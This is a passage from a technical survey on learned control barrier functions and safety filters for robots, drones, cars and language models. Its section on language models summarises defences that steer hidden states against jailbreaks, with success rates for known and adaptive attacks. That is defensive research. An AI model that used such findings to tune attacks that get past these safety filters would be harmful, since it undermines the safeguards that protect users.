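Part of the 45% difference arises because the gradient penalty made the switching filter's corrections larger. The two filters that use the decrease condition differ by only 1.3 to 1.1, and that difference disappeared when $\eta$ was 0.3 instead of 0.05. The averages also include only the steps at which a filter intervened, so they don't show whether the gentler filter intervened more often.

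The robot test is more convincing. The researchers trained the task policy on 215 demonstrations, deliberately including some in which the robot grasps the bag by its closed end, which can spill the sweets. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The unfiltered policy was always unsafe from one position, always safe from another, and sometimes unsafe from the third. A trial counts as a success if the robot lifts the bag without a spill, and as a stall if it never lifts the bag.

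| Filter | Success, unsafe start | Success, safe start | Success, varied start | All: success | All: stalls | All: spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Switching | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Decrease condition, no gradient penalty | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| LatentCBF | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but the first two did so by stopping the robot from lifting the bag. LatentCBF guided the arm towards a safe grasp. In the varied case it still stalled in 60% of trials, sometimes because its corrections took the robot into situations the task policy had never encountered. The overall figure of 80% depends on the mix of starting positions, because most of the gain comes from one position.

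A separate test shows that the mixed training data helps. The robot held the bag by its closed end and followed a fixed diagonal lift that always caused a spill without a filter. LatentCBF blocked the dangerous part of the motion and let the robot slide the bag along the table. With the version trained without task-policy data, the robot moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

There were no spills in sixty trials, but the true spill rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Nakamura and colleagues give no formal guarantee, because the representation, the dynamics and the critic are all learned approximations.

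The same two faults appear in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, although its latent state encodes a robot arm's joint angles and hand position instead of images. Replacing a saturated collision classifier with a barrier raised the planner's success rate around a fixed obstacle to 75.6%, 12 percentage points above the best of 35 tuned classifiers. With random obstacles, success fell to 33%. The paper attributes the drop to the training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles and so visited different states than the corrected planner does.

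### When the view changes

A barrier that depends on what a robot currently observes has another difficulty. If $h$ is a function of the state $x$ and an observation $o$, the chain rule gives

$$\dot h = \nabla_x h\cdot\dot x + \nabla_o h\cdot\dot o.$$

The second term depends on how the view will change, and nobody can predict an obstacle that has not come into view. In *ORN-CBF*, Derajić and colleagues avoid the term by holding the observation, a map of nearby obstacles, fixed between sensor updates, and each update produces a new barrier. A large network processes the map once per update and outputs the weights of a small network, which the filter can evaluate many times before the next update.

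The robot is safe only if it is still in the certified set when the barrier changes, so it must detect obstacles from far enough away to stop. Suppose the braking car has a top speed of 3 and its camera updates every 0.1 time units. A wall can be up to 0.3 units inside the field of view before the camera reports it, and the car needs another 4.5 units to stop, so the camera must have a range of at least 4.8 units. Derajić and colleagues leave out obstacles that suddenly emerge from behind others, a problem that no viewing range can solve.

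### Carrying a proof from the latent space to the robot

A latent state with few variables would make the proofs of the previous section computationally feasible, but such a proof would cover only the latent model, not the robot. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out when a proof about the latent model also holds for the robot.

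Let $E$ be the encoder, and fix a controller that acts on the latent state. At each real state, compare how fast the code $E(x)$ actually changes with how fast the latent model predicts it will change. Let $e$ be the largest difference over the whole region. If $h$ is a valid barrier for the latent model with gain $\kappa$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, then on the real system

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,h(E(x)) \;\ge\; -\kappa\,h(E(x)) - L\,e.$$

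At $h = -Le/\kappa$ the right-hand side is zero, so the real system can't leave the set where $h(E(x)) \ge -Le/\kappa$. With $L=2$, $e=0.05$ and $\kappa=1$, the barrier can fall no lower than $-0.1$. The real system is safe if the encoder maps no failure state into this slightly larger set.

The encoder must therefore not give a failure the same code as a state in the set. If it ignored small round objects, for example, a spilled bag and an unspilled one could have the same code, and no latent barrier could separate them. The encoder must also keep whatever determines the motion. If it kept the car's distance and dropped its speed, it would still separate crashes from other states, but the model could predict only one rate of approach for each distance. If the true rate can be anything from 0 to 3, $e$ is at least 1.5.

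Lutkus and colleagues tested the theory on a cart-pole that they compressed from four variables to two, and on collision avoidance between two vehicles. For a camera-based robot, $e$ is hard to bound because it is a maximum over all real states, while training reduces an average error over recorded ones. Bounding it requires checking the original high-dimensional system, which using a latent space was meant to avoid.

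### Barriers on language models

Several groups have applied barriers to language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The clearest test is *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026). There, the state is the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that one of the model's middle layers computes at each token. The action is a change to that list, and the barrier is a small network that classifies hidden states as safe or unsafe.

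The labels cover whole responses, so every token of a harmful answer counts as unsafe, including its innocent opening words. Training uses only the safe and unsafe terms of the usual loss, without a decrease term. During generation, if the classifier's output falls below zero, a formula changes the hidden state just enough to satisfy

$$\nabla h(z)\cdot u + \kappa\,h(z) \ge 0.$$

This is the decrease condition for the dynamics $\dot z = u$, in which the filter controls every coordinate directly and without limits. As in other systems without input limits, almost any candidate is a valid barrier, so the condition barely constrains the learned function. The condition does set the direction and size of the correction. Steering starts only after the hidden state has left the certified set, so a higher gain makes the correction stronger, whereas a higher gain makes the braking car's filter more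 permissive.

The assumed dynamics also differ from the model's real dynamics. The next hidden state depends on which token the model samples and on how its layers process the text so far, and the barrier uses no information about either. Tran and colleagues claim only local invariance under the assumed one-step dynamics, and state that they have no worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

In experiments, the method works well against known attacks. The table compares each model without and with steering. The known attacks use the same nine methods as the training data, but request harmful behaviours that were not in it. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

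| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% | 74% → 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% | 25% → 13% |

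The adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on one model, and another model lost about half its mathematics score. Raising the gain tenfold on Qwen2 halved the adaptive attack's success rate to 13%, but the model then refused 60% of harmless prompts. The classifier's gradient seems to matter, because the defence was much weaker when the researchers used the same classifier only to decide when to push the hidden state in a fixed direction.

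Other work uses more realistic dynamics. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes a method that controls a language model through one extra token at the start of every prompt. Under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier is then a control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights. This holds whether or not the classifier recognises toxic text, so we learn little from it about any particular classifier. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) also act on the first token in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, while the classifier reads the last one. They treat the model as a continuous-time system and prove that the text keeps a set distance from the toxicity threshold, assuming that the control has no limits and can change continuously.

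Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define failure by the outcomes of an agent's actions in the world. Their language-model agents drive a simulated car, shop online or advise a driver. The state is an encoding of the text the agent has read and written, the action is its next output, and the dynamics are those of the simulated road or shop. For a shopping agent, the margin could be the user's bank balance minus a month's living costs. A reachability critic learns from these outcomes whether failure is still avoidable, so its zero level has the same meaning as it does for a robot.

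Their filter switches to a learned fallback policy when the critic's value for the proposed output is not positive. They argue that this is better than refusing to act, since an agent that refuses to steer a fast car near an obstacle can cause a crash. In their simulations, the filter kept agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without making them worse at their tasks. They do not use a decrease condition, but a filter could impose one by scoring several candidate outputs, as LatentCBF scores motions. This would limit how quickly an agent may use up its remaining margin, which is more meaningful than limiting how a hidden state moves.

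## Running the filter and diagnosing its failures

The filter runs in a short loop, but most of the steps can fail in ways that checking the barrier alone would miss. Before starting, the engineer confirms that $h$ is comfortably above zero at the machine's current state and that this state lies in the region the network was trained on. At each control step, the filter does the following.

1. Estimate the state at the moment when the action will take effect.
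2. Evaluate $h$ and its gradient there.
3. Solve the quadratic program for the allowed action nearest to the nominal one.
4. If no action qualifies, apply a fallback chosen in advance, such as the action that raises $h$ fastest.
5. Record $h$, the size of the correction and whether the program had a solution.

The engineer must also choose which commands to correct. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), the filter for a Unitree G1 humanoid changes only the commanded forward, sideways and turning velocities, and the robot's own walking controller moves the joints. This leaves only three commands to correct, but the barrier has to account for how well the walking controller follows them.

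### Choosing the gain

Suppose a driver coasts towards the wall at speed 2. With the exact barrier $h = d - s^2/2$, coasting satisfies the decrease condition as long as $\kappa h \ge s$, so the filter starts to brake at $d = 2 + 2/\kappa$. From then on, it brakes just hard enough to satisfy the condition.

| Gain $\kappa$ | Distance at which braking starts | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 51% |
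| 1 | 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 2.4 | over 99% |

With a gain of 0.5, the car stops gently, but the filter intervenes when the car still has three times the distance it needs to stop. With a gain of 5, the filter intervenes later and then uses nearly all the braking power, leaving little to correct for errors.

The gain also has a lower limit, below which some certified states have no permitted action. For example, a barrier trained at a gain of 2 may fail at 1. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) proves that a control barrier-value function computed with one gain stays valid at any higher gain. Raising the gain only adds permitted actions inside the certified set and changes nothing at its edge, where $h=0$. A reachability value corresponds to a gain of zero, so it works with any positive gain.

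In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) wrote a barrier by hand for a car steering around a round obstacle and used a neural network only to compute the corrected steering. They proved that above a certain gain, any steering angle that is safe at the edge of the certified set is also safe further out in the same orientation, so an algorithm has to check only the edge. In a driving simulator, the filter cut collisions with pedestrians by at least 99.4%.

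Changing the gain does little if $h$ is nearly flat inside the certified set. Nakamura and colleagues found that lowering the gain barely changed their filter's behavior until they smoothed the margin function.

### A learned barrier in flight

In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) trained a neural barrier function entirely in simulation and used it as a safety filter on a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor. The barrier's inputs are the quadrotor's horizontal position and velocity and 32 laser distances. The filter corrects the quadrotor's horizontal acceleration, which is limited to 2 metres per second squared. It runs 20 times a second with a gain of 2 and evaluates the barrier at four points around the robot's body.

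Each laser scan defines a new barrier, and the robot may lie outside the new certified set even though it was inside the previous one. The filter therefore adopts a new scan only if the new barrier certifies the current state. Otherwise, it keeps the old scan and uses the robot's velocity to estimate how far it has moved since. This works because the robot only needs to stay in one valid certified set at a time. The estimate drifts, so the filter limits how long it relies on an old scan.

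On states not used in training, the barrier wrongly classified 0.08% of the failure states as safe, and the decrease condition failed at 1.1% of all states. In simulation, the nominal policy accelerated constantly towards walls and pillars and would have crashed in every run without the filter. With the filter and perfect sensing, between 97.0% and 99.7% of 1,000 runs ended without a collision, depending on the number of pillars.

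The real quadrotor flew down a cluttered corridor under the same constant command, steered around the obstacles and stopped in front of the last one. In a forest, a pilot tried to fly it into tree trunks and foliage, and the filter prevented a crash. These flights show that the method can work outside a simulator, but Harms and colleagues report no failure rate for them.

Later flights used different kinds of barrier. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes flights with a quadrotor of the same size and mass, but uses a formula to combine the 400 nearest occupied cells of a map into one barrier. This method avoids training but, unlike Harms and colleagues' filter, needs a map. Derajić's October 2026 dissertation reports that learned reachability functions avoided collisions better than hand-designed methods on ground and aerial robots, especially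 around moving obstacles.

### When no action qualifies

If the quadratic program has no solution, the value of $h$ helps identify the cause. When $h$ is near zero, the gain has almost no effect on the barrier condition, so the barrier is invalid there. When $h$ is well above zero, the gain may be too low.

Many filters avoid an unsolvable program by adding a *slack variable* $\delta \ge 0$, which relaxes the decrease condition to

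$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h - \delta,$$

and adding a penalty on $\delta$ to the objective. The program then always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe. If the slack never exceeds some value $\delta$, then $h$ can fall as low as $-\delta/\kappa$. For the braking car, a slack of 0.2 at a gain of 1 allows $h=-0.2$, from which the car hits the wall at a speed of at least 0.63.

The form of the penalty on the slack $\delta$ matters too. At $d=3$, $s=2$ with a gain of 1, an accelerating driver's car must brake at half strength, which the brakes can easily do. With a penalty of $\tfrac12\rho\,\delta^2$, the filter still uses some slack, because a small $\delta$ adds almost nothing to the objective. It brakes at 20% for $\rho=1$ and at 46% for $\rho=10$. A penalty of $\rho\,\delta$ gives exactly 50% for any $\rho$ of at least 0.75. Harms and colleagues use this linear form with a large weight.

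Actuator limits should stay strict constraints, since no penalty can make a motor exceed them. Vamsi and colleagues' filter enforces them strictly and stayed within them in every episode of a benchmark. An earlier method, which only penalised exceeding them during training, stayed within them in 53% of episodes.

A filter can be unsafe even if its solver always finds an action. Tonkens and colleagues call a barrier *invalid* if the filter's optimization problem has no solution at some certified states, and *unsafe* if the problem always has a solution but the certified set includes failure states. An unsafe barrier never triggers a solver error, so the engineer has to compare $h$ with the actual distance to failure to detect it.

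### Accurate values, wrong slopes

The filter can correct the action badly even when the network gives the right value of $h$, because the correction depends on the gradient. At $d=3$, $s=2$, the exact barrier's slope with respect to speed is $-2$. If the network's slope were $+2$, the filter would require the car to *accelerate* at half strength or harder. Vamsi and colleagues' race car failed this way when its front tyres lost grip.

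Even a correct slope causes trouble where it is close to zero. The exact car barrier's slope with respect to speed is zero when the car is at rest, so the filter permits full acceleration from a standstill at any distance from the wall. This is harmless with continuous control, because the filter intervenes as soon as the car moves. But if the controller updates every 0.1 time units and the car starts at rest 0.005 units from the wall, one step of full acceleration carries it exactly to the wall, at speed 0.1.

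*Addressing Relative Degree Issues in Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to avoid states where a control has no immediate effect on $h$. If the certified set is closed and bounded, a smooth $h$ must have a peak inside it, where the gradient is zero. With two or more state variables, such states also exist on the edge of the set for any control that always pushes the state in the same direction. Near these states, the filter can switch rapidly between making no correction and making a large one.

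One remedy for a barrier with zero slope is to use several barriers, each responsible for part of the safe set's edge. For a robot that must stay between two walls, $h = (x-x_{\min})(x_{\max}-x)$ has zero slope halfway between them, but neither $x - x_{\min}$ nor $x_{\max}-x$ has a flat point. For more complicated sets, the method trains each network to have a prescribed gradient and to be zero along its part of the edge. The method was tested on a real quadrotor.

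The cautious barrier $h = d - 0.1\,s - s^2/2$ is enough for the parked car. Its slope in $s$ is $-0.1$ at rest, and with a gain of 1 it limits the acceleration to 5%.

A small slope also magnifies other errors, since the filter divides by it to find the correction. At speed 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the car's predicted $\dot h$ shifts the limit on $u$ by 0.5. Vamsi and colleagues conclude more generally that the effect of errors in their learned models depends on how strongly the action influences the barrier.

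### Crossing the boundary between control steps

The quadratic program checks the rate of change of $h$ at the start of a control step and then holds the action until the next step. Suppose the filter for the coasting car uses a gain of 20 and a step of 0.1. At speed 2, it does nothing until $h$ falls below $s/\kappa = 0.1$, which happens at $d=2.1$. If a step begins at $d=2.15$, the condition holds, so the car coasts for the whole step and reaches $d=1.95$. It now needs 2 units to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of 0.32 even under full braking.

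During one step of coasting, $h$ falls by $s\,\Delta t$. The filter permits coasting only while $h \ge s/\kappa$, so the car cannot cross the boundary in that step if

$$\kappa\,\Delta t \le 1.$$

With a gain of 5 and the same step, this product is 0.5. At $d=2.35$, the filter already requires braking at one-eighth strength, and $h$ is still about 0.18 after the step. In Harms and colleagues' flights, the product was 0.1.

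This upper limit on the gain can conflict with the lower limit. For an obstacle with a 4-metre radius and one of the settings Ferlez and colleagues illustrate, their theorem requires a gain of at least 2.06 times the car's top speed. At a top speed of 10 metres per second, the gain must be at least 20.6 per second, so the controller would have to update at least 21 times a second.

The simple rule isn't enough for a car accelerating at very low speed, as in the parked car example. Checking the discrete-time condition with the exact next state covers both cases, but the program is then no longer quadratic. With $\eta = 0.1$, this check would limit the parked car's acceleration to 9%.

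The discrete condition still covers only the moments when the controller updates, so a simulation should also measure clearance between updates. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026), a simulated quadrotor came within 6.2 centimetres of an obstacle's safety zone at the updates and within 6.0 centimetres between them. The difference was small here, but it grows with speed and step length.

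### Model error, delay and noise

If the machine doesn't move as the model predicts, $h$ can fall faster than the filter allows. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives an example with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on a sideways-sloping ramp with slippery plates. The nominal controller and a filter that assumed no disturbance both consistently let the robot slide out of the safe area. A filter that allowed for random disturbances kept it inside in four of five runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

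Engineers can also build the allowance for disturbances at run time, as Knoedler and colleagues did for their small quadcopter. They also tested their filter on a simulated off-road car, which had a crash rate of 80% with its planner alone. A hand-designed barrier reduced this to 15%, a policy barrier without the allowance to 12%, and a policy barrier with it to 9%. Most of the improvement came from having any filter. The allowance mattered far more on the quadcopter, because the filter's model of the real machine was much cruder.

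Tonkens and colleagues instead use the repair method described earlier while the robot is moving, updating the barrier's grid values whenever the robot detects wind or a new obstacle. They demonstrated this on ground vehicles and quadcopters.

Delay has a similar effect to a wrong model. At speed 2, a car whose brakes respond 0.1 time units late needs 2.2 units to stop instead of 2. In Harms and colleagues' simulations with slightly noisy laser readings, a delay of 0.1 seconds raised the collision rate from 2.2% to 5.0% with three pillars and from 0.3% to 1.7% with ten. If the delay is known, the filter can evaluate $h$ at the state predicted for when the action takes effect. An unpredictable delay requires a margin.

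Sensor noise mostly makes the corrections erratic. Suppose a sensor measures the car's distance to within 0.01, and the controller computes the car's speed from two readings 0.1 time units apart. The speed can then be wrong by up to 0.2. At $d=3$, $s=2$, the required braking jumps between 23% and 74%, when the correct figure is 50%. Taking readings ten times as often makes the possible speed error ten times larger, so shortening a time step that is too long can make the corrections more erratic.

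One remedy is to smooth the measurements first, but smoothing adds lag. If the controller smooths the distance with a time constant of 0.2, a car approaching at speed 2 appears 0.4 units farther away than it is. At a true distance of 1.9, the smoothed distance is 2.3, so the filter detects no emergency. *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, 2026) proves the general result that the smoothed value of $h$ can still be positive when the machine has already crossed the boundary.

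Malik instead builds the smoothing into the barrier constraint and adds an allowance for the lag. The constraint then depends on recent history as well as the present state. In simulations of a system in which the action affects the constrained quantity only through its third derivative, every run stayed safe, and the commands varied at least 99% less than with conventional barriers. The barriers in these simulations were formulas, and nobody has yet shown the same result with a neural barrier on a real machine.

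### Stalling against the boundary

A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it permanently before it reaches its goal. Suppose a robot heads for a goal directly behind a round pillar. The nominal action points at the pillar's centre, so the nearest safe action is to slow down, and turning left or right would be no closer to the nominal action. The robot creeps up to the pillar and stays there. A small sideways push would free it, but if the obstacle is a wide wall, the robot slides along it and stops at the point nearest the goal.

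*Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026) uses such a push. In one simulation, an added disturbance freed a system that had settled near the boundary, then faded as the system moved away. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) changes the program itself, assuming a nominal policy that would reach the target if nothing were in the way. Inside the certified set, the target is then the only resting point. The change also removes resting points on the set's edge at which the action has no effect on $h$, but other resting points on the edge can remain.

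A more thorough remedy is to include the task in the barrier. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, did this for a Go2 that has to jump a 25-centimetre gap. Let $\ell$ be the safety margin and let $b$ be positive when the robot has reached its target, here the far side. Leaving out disturbances, they learn two values:

$$V_{\text{stay}}(x)=\min\big\{\ell(x),\,b(x),\,\max_u V_{\text{stay}}(F(x,u))\big\},$$
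$$V_{\text{reach}}(x)=\min\big\{\tilde\ell(x),\ \max\{V_{\text{stay}}(x),\ \max_u V_{\text{reach}}(F(x,u))\}\big\}.$$

$V_{\text{stay}}$ is non-negative where the robot can stay safely on the far side forever, and $V_{\text{reach}}$ is non-negative where it can still reach such a state. Under the margin $\tilde\ell$, a landing from which the robot must fall also counts as a failure. The filter applies the discrete decrease condition to $V_{\text{reach}}$ until the robot arrives and to $V_{\text{stay}}$ afterwards. Like the earlier filters built on state-action critics, it needs no dynamics model.

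They compared this filter with one that only avoids failure and one that also aims to reach the target, running each 1,000 times in simulation. They made the same comparison in simulated car races. In the jumps, a trained adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons of force.

| Filter | Jump: no failure | Jump: crossed and stayed safe | Race: no collision | Overtakes per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
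| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.7% | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| Reach target | 63.4% | 63.3% | 56.8% | 3.6 |
| Reach target and stay | 86.9% | 86.9% | 98.0% | 9.6 |

The filter that only avoided failure left the robot on the near side and the car stuck behind a slower one. With the full filter, the real Go2 gathered speed, crouched, jumped and landed safely, although its nominal policy could only walk forward. This is strong evidence that a filter can keep a robot safe without giving up the task. But the theorem guarantees only that success stays possible, not that the robot makes progress, and it assumes exact values, which the learned critics don't provide.

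### Small corrections now, large ones later

The quadratic program minimises the correction at the present step without accounting for the corrections that later steps will require. If the coasting driver's car brakes fully for 2 time units, the squared correction adds up to 2. Braking at half strength for 4 time units reduces the total to 1, but the filter has to start at $d=4$, when coasting is still safe.

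Autenrieb and colleagues train a network $W(x)$ to estimate the total squared correction still to come from a state. Their filter keeps the discrete decrease condition as a strict constraint and adds a second one,

$$W(x') - W(x) + \lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \le \delta,$$

where $x'$ is the next state and the filter pays a penalty for the slack $\delta$. A correction now is acceptable if it lowers the expected future corrections by at least as much. Only this second constraint can relax, so errors in $W$ make the filter less efficient but not less safe.

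They tested it on a simulated quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles, from 100 new starting states. The barriers were formulas, and only $W$ was a neural network.

| Filter | Average total correction | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200.5 | 0.3 ms |
| With learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.3 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 25 ms |

The learned cost gave most of the benefit of planning in about an eighth of the time. In one run, the filter made a small correction at the start, while the nominal action was still permitted, and the minimum distance to an obstacle's safety zone increased from 6 to 22 centimetres. Two other networks trained on the same data saved about as much. However, $W$ is specific to one nominal policy and one arrangement of obstacles, so it must be retrained if either changes.

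### Reading the log

Several of these failures look alike because they all end with $h$ below zero. The recorded values of $h$, the actions and the solver's status usually show which one occurred.

| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No solution, or positive slack, with $h$ near zero | Invalid barrier | Compute the highest $\dot h$ over all allowed actions at that state |
| No solution with $h$ well above zero | Gain too low | Solve again with a higher gain |
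| Corrections towards danger, or sudden switching | Slope wrong or near zero | Change the action slightly in a simulator and compare the change in $h$ with the prediction |
| $h$ turns negative within one step, even in simulation | Step too long for the gain | Halve the step |
| $h$ falls faster on the machine than in simulation | Model error or delay | Compare predicted and measured next states, with and without a time shift |
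| Corrections flicker although the motion is steady | Sensor noise | Add recorded noise to a noise-free simulation |
| Machine stands still while the filter stays active | Nominal policy opposes the barrier | Turn the nominal action slightly sideways |
| No violations, but late and large corrections | Short-sighted filter | Compare the total correction with that of a filter that plans ahead |

### What a closed-loop test should report

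A test of the complete system should report how often it violates safety, with a confidence interval. Harms and colleagues' best simulated result was three collisions in 1,000 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.1% and 0.9%. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. Oh and colleagues give confidence intervals for all their safety rates. For the jump, the intervals for the filter that only avoids failure and the full filter overlap, so the difference between 85.6% and 86.9% may be due to chance.

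Running each filter on the same set of starting conditions makes comparisons more sensitive. Vamsi and colleagues fixed every setting before they generated their 200 test tracks, and all 12 differences in safety favoured the filter. If the filter made no difference, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 0.0005. Even with no unsafe runs in 200, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 1.5%.

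The report should also state how often the filter changed the action, the average and maximum size of those changes, and how often the filter needed slack or a fallback. It should include task success alongside the safety figures, because a robot that stays on one side of a gap can look as safe as one that jumps across.

Finally, the nominal policy determines how hard the test is, since a good policy may rarely come near the boundary. Constant acceleration towards an obstacle tests braking, a goal directly behind an obstacle tests for stalling, and starting from rest beside a wall tests for vanishing slopes. An engineer can also train a policy to make $h$ as low as possible despite the filter, much as Oh and colleagues train an adversary to push their robot. Harms and colleagues' pilot acted as the adversary in the forest, but a simulated adversary can make thousands of attempts, far more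 than a person can fly.
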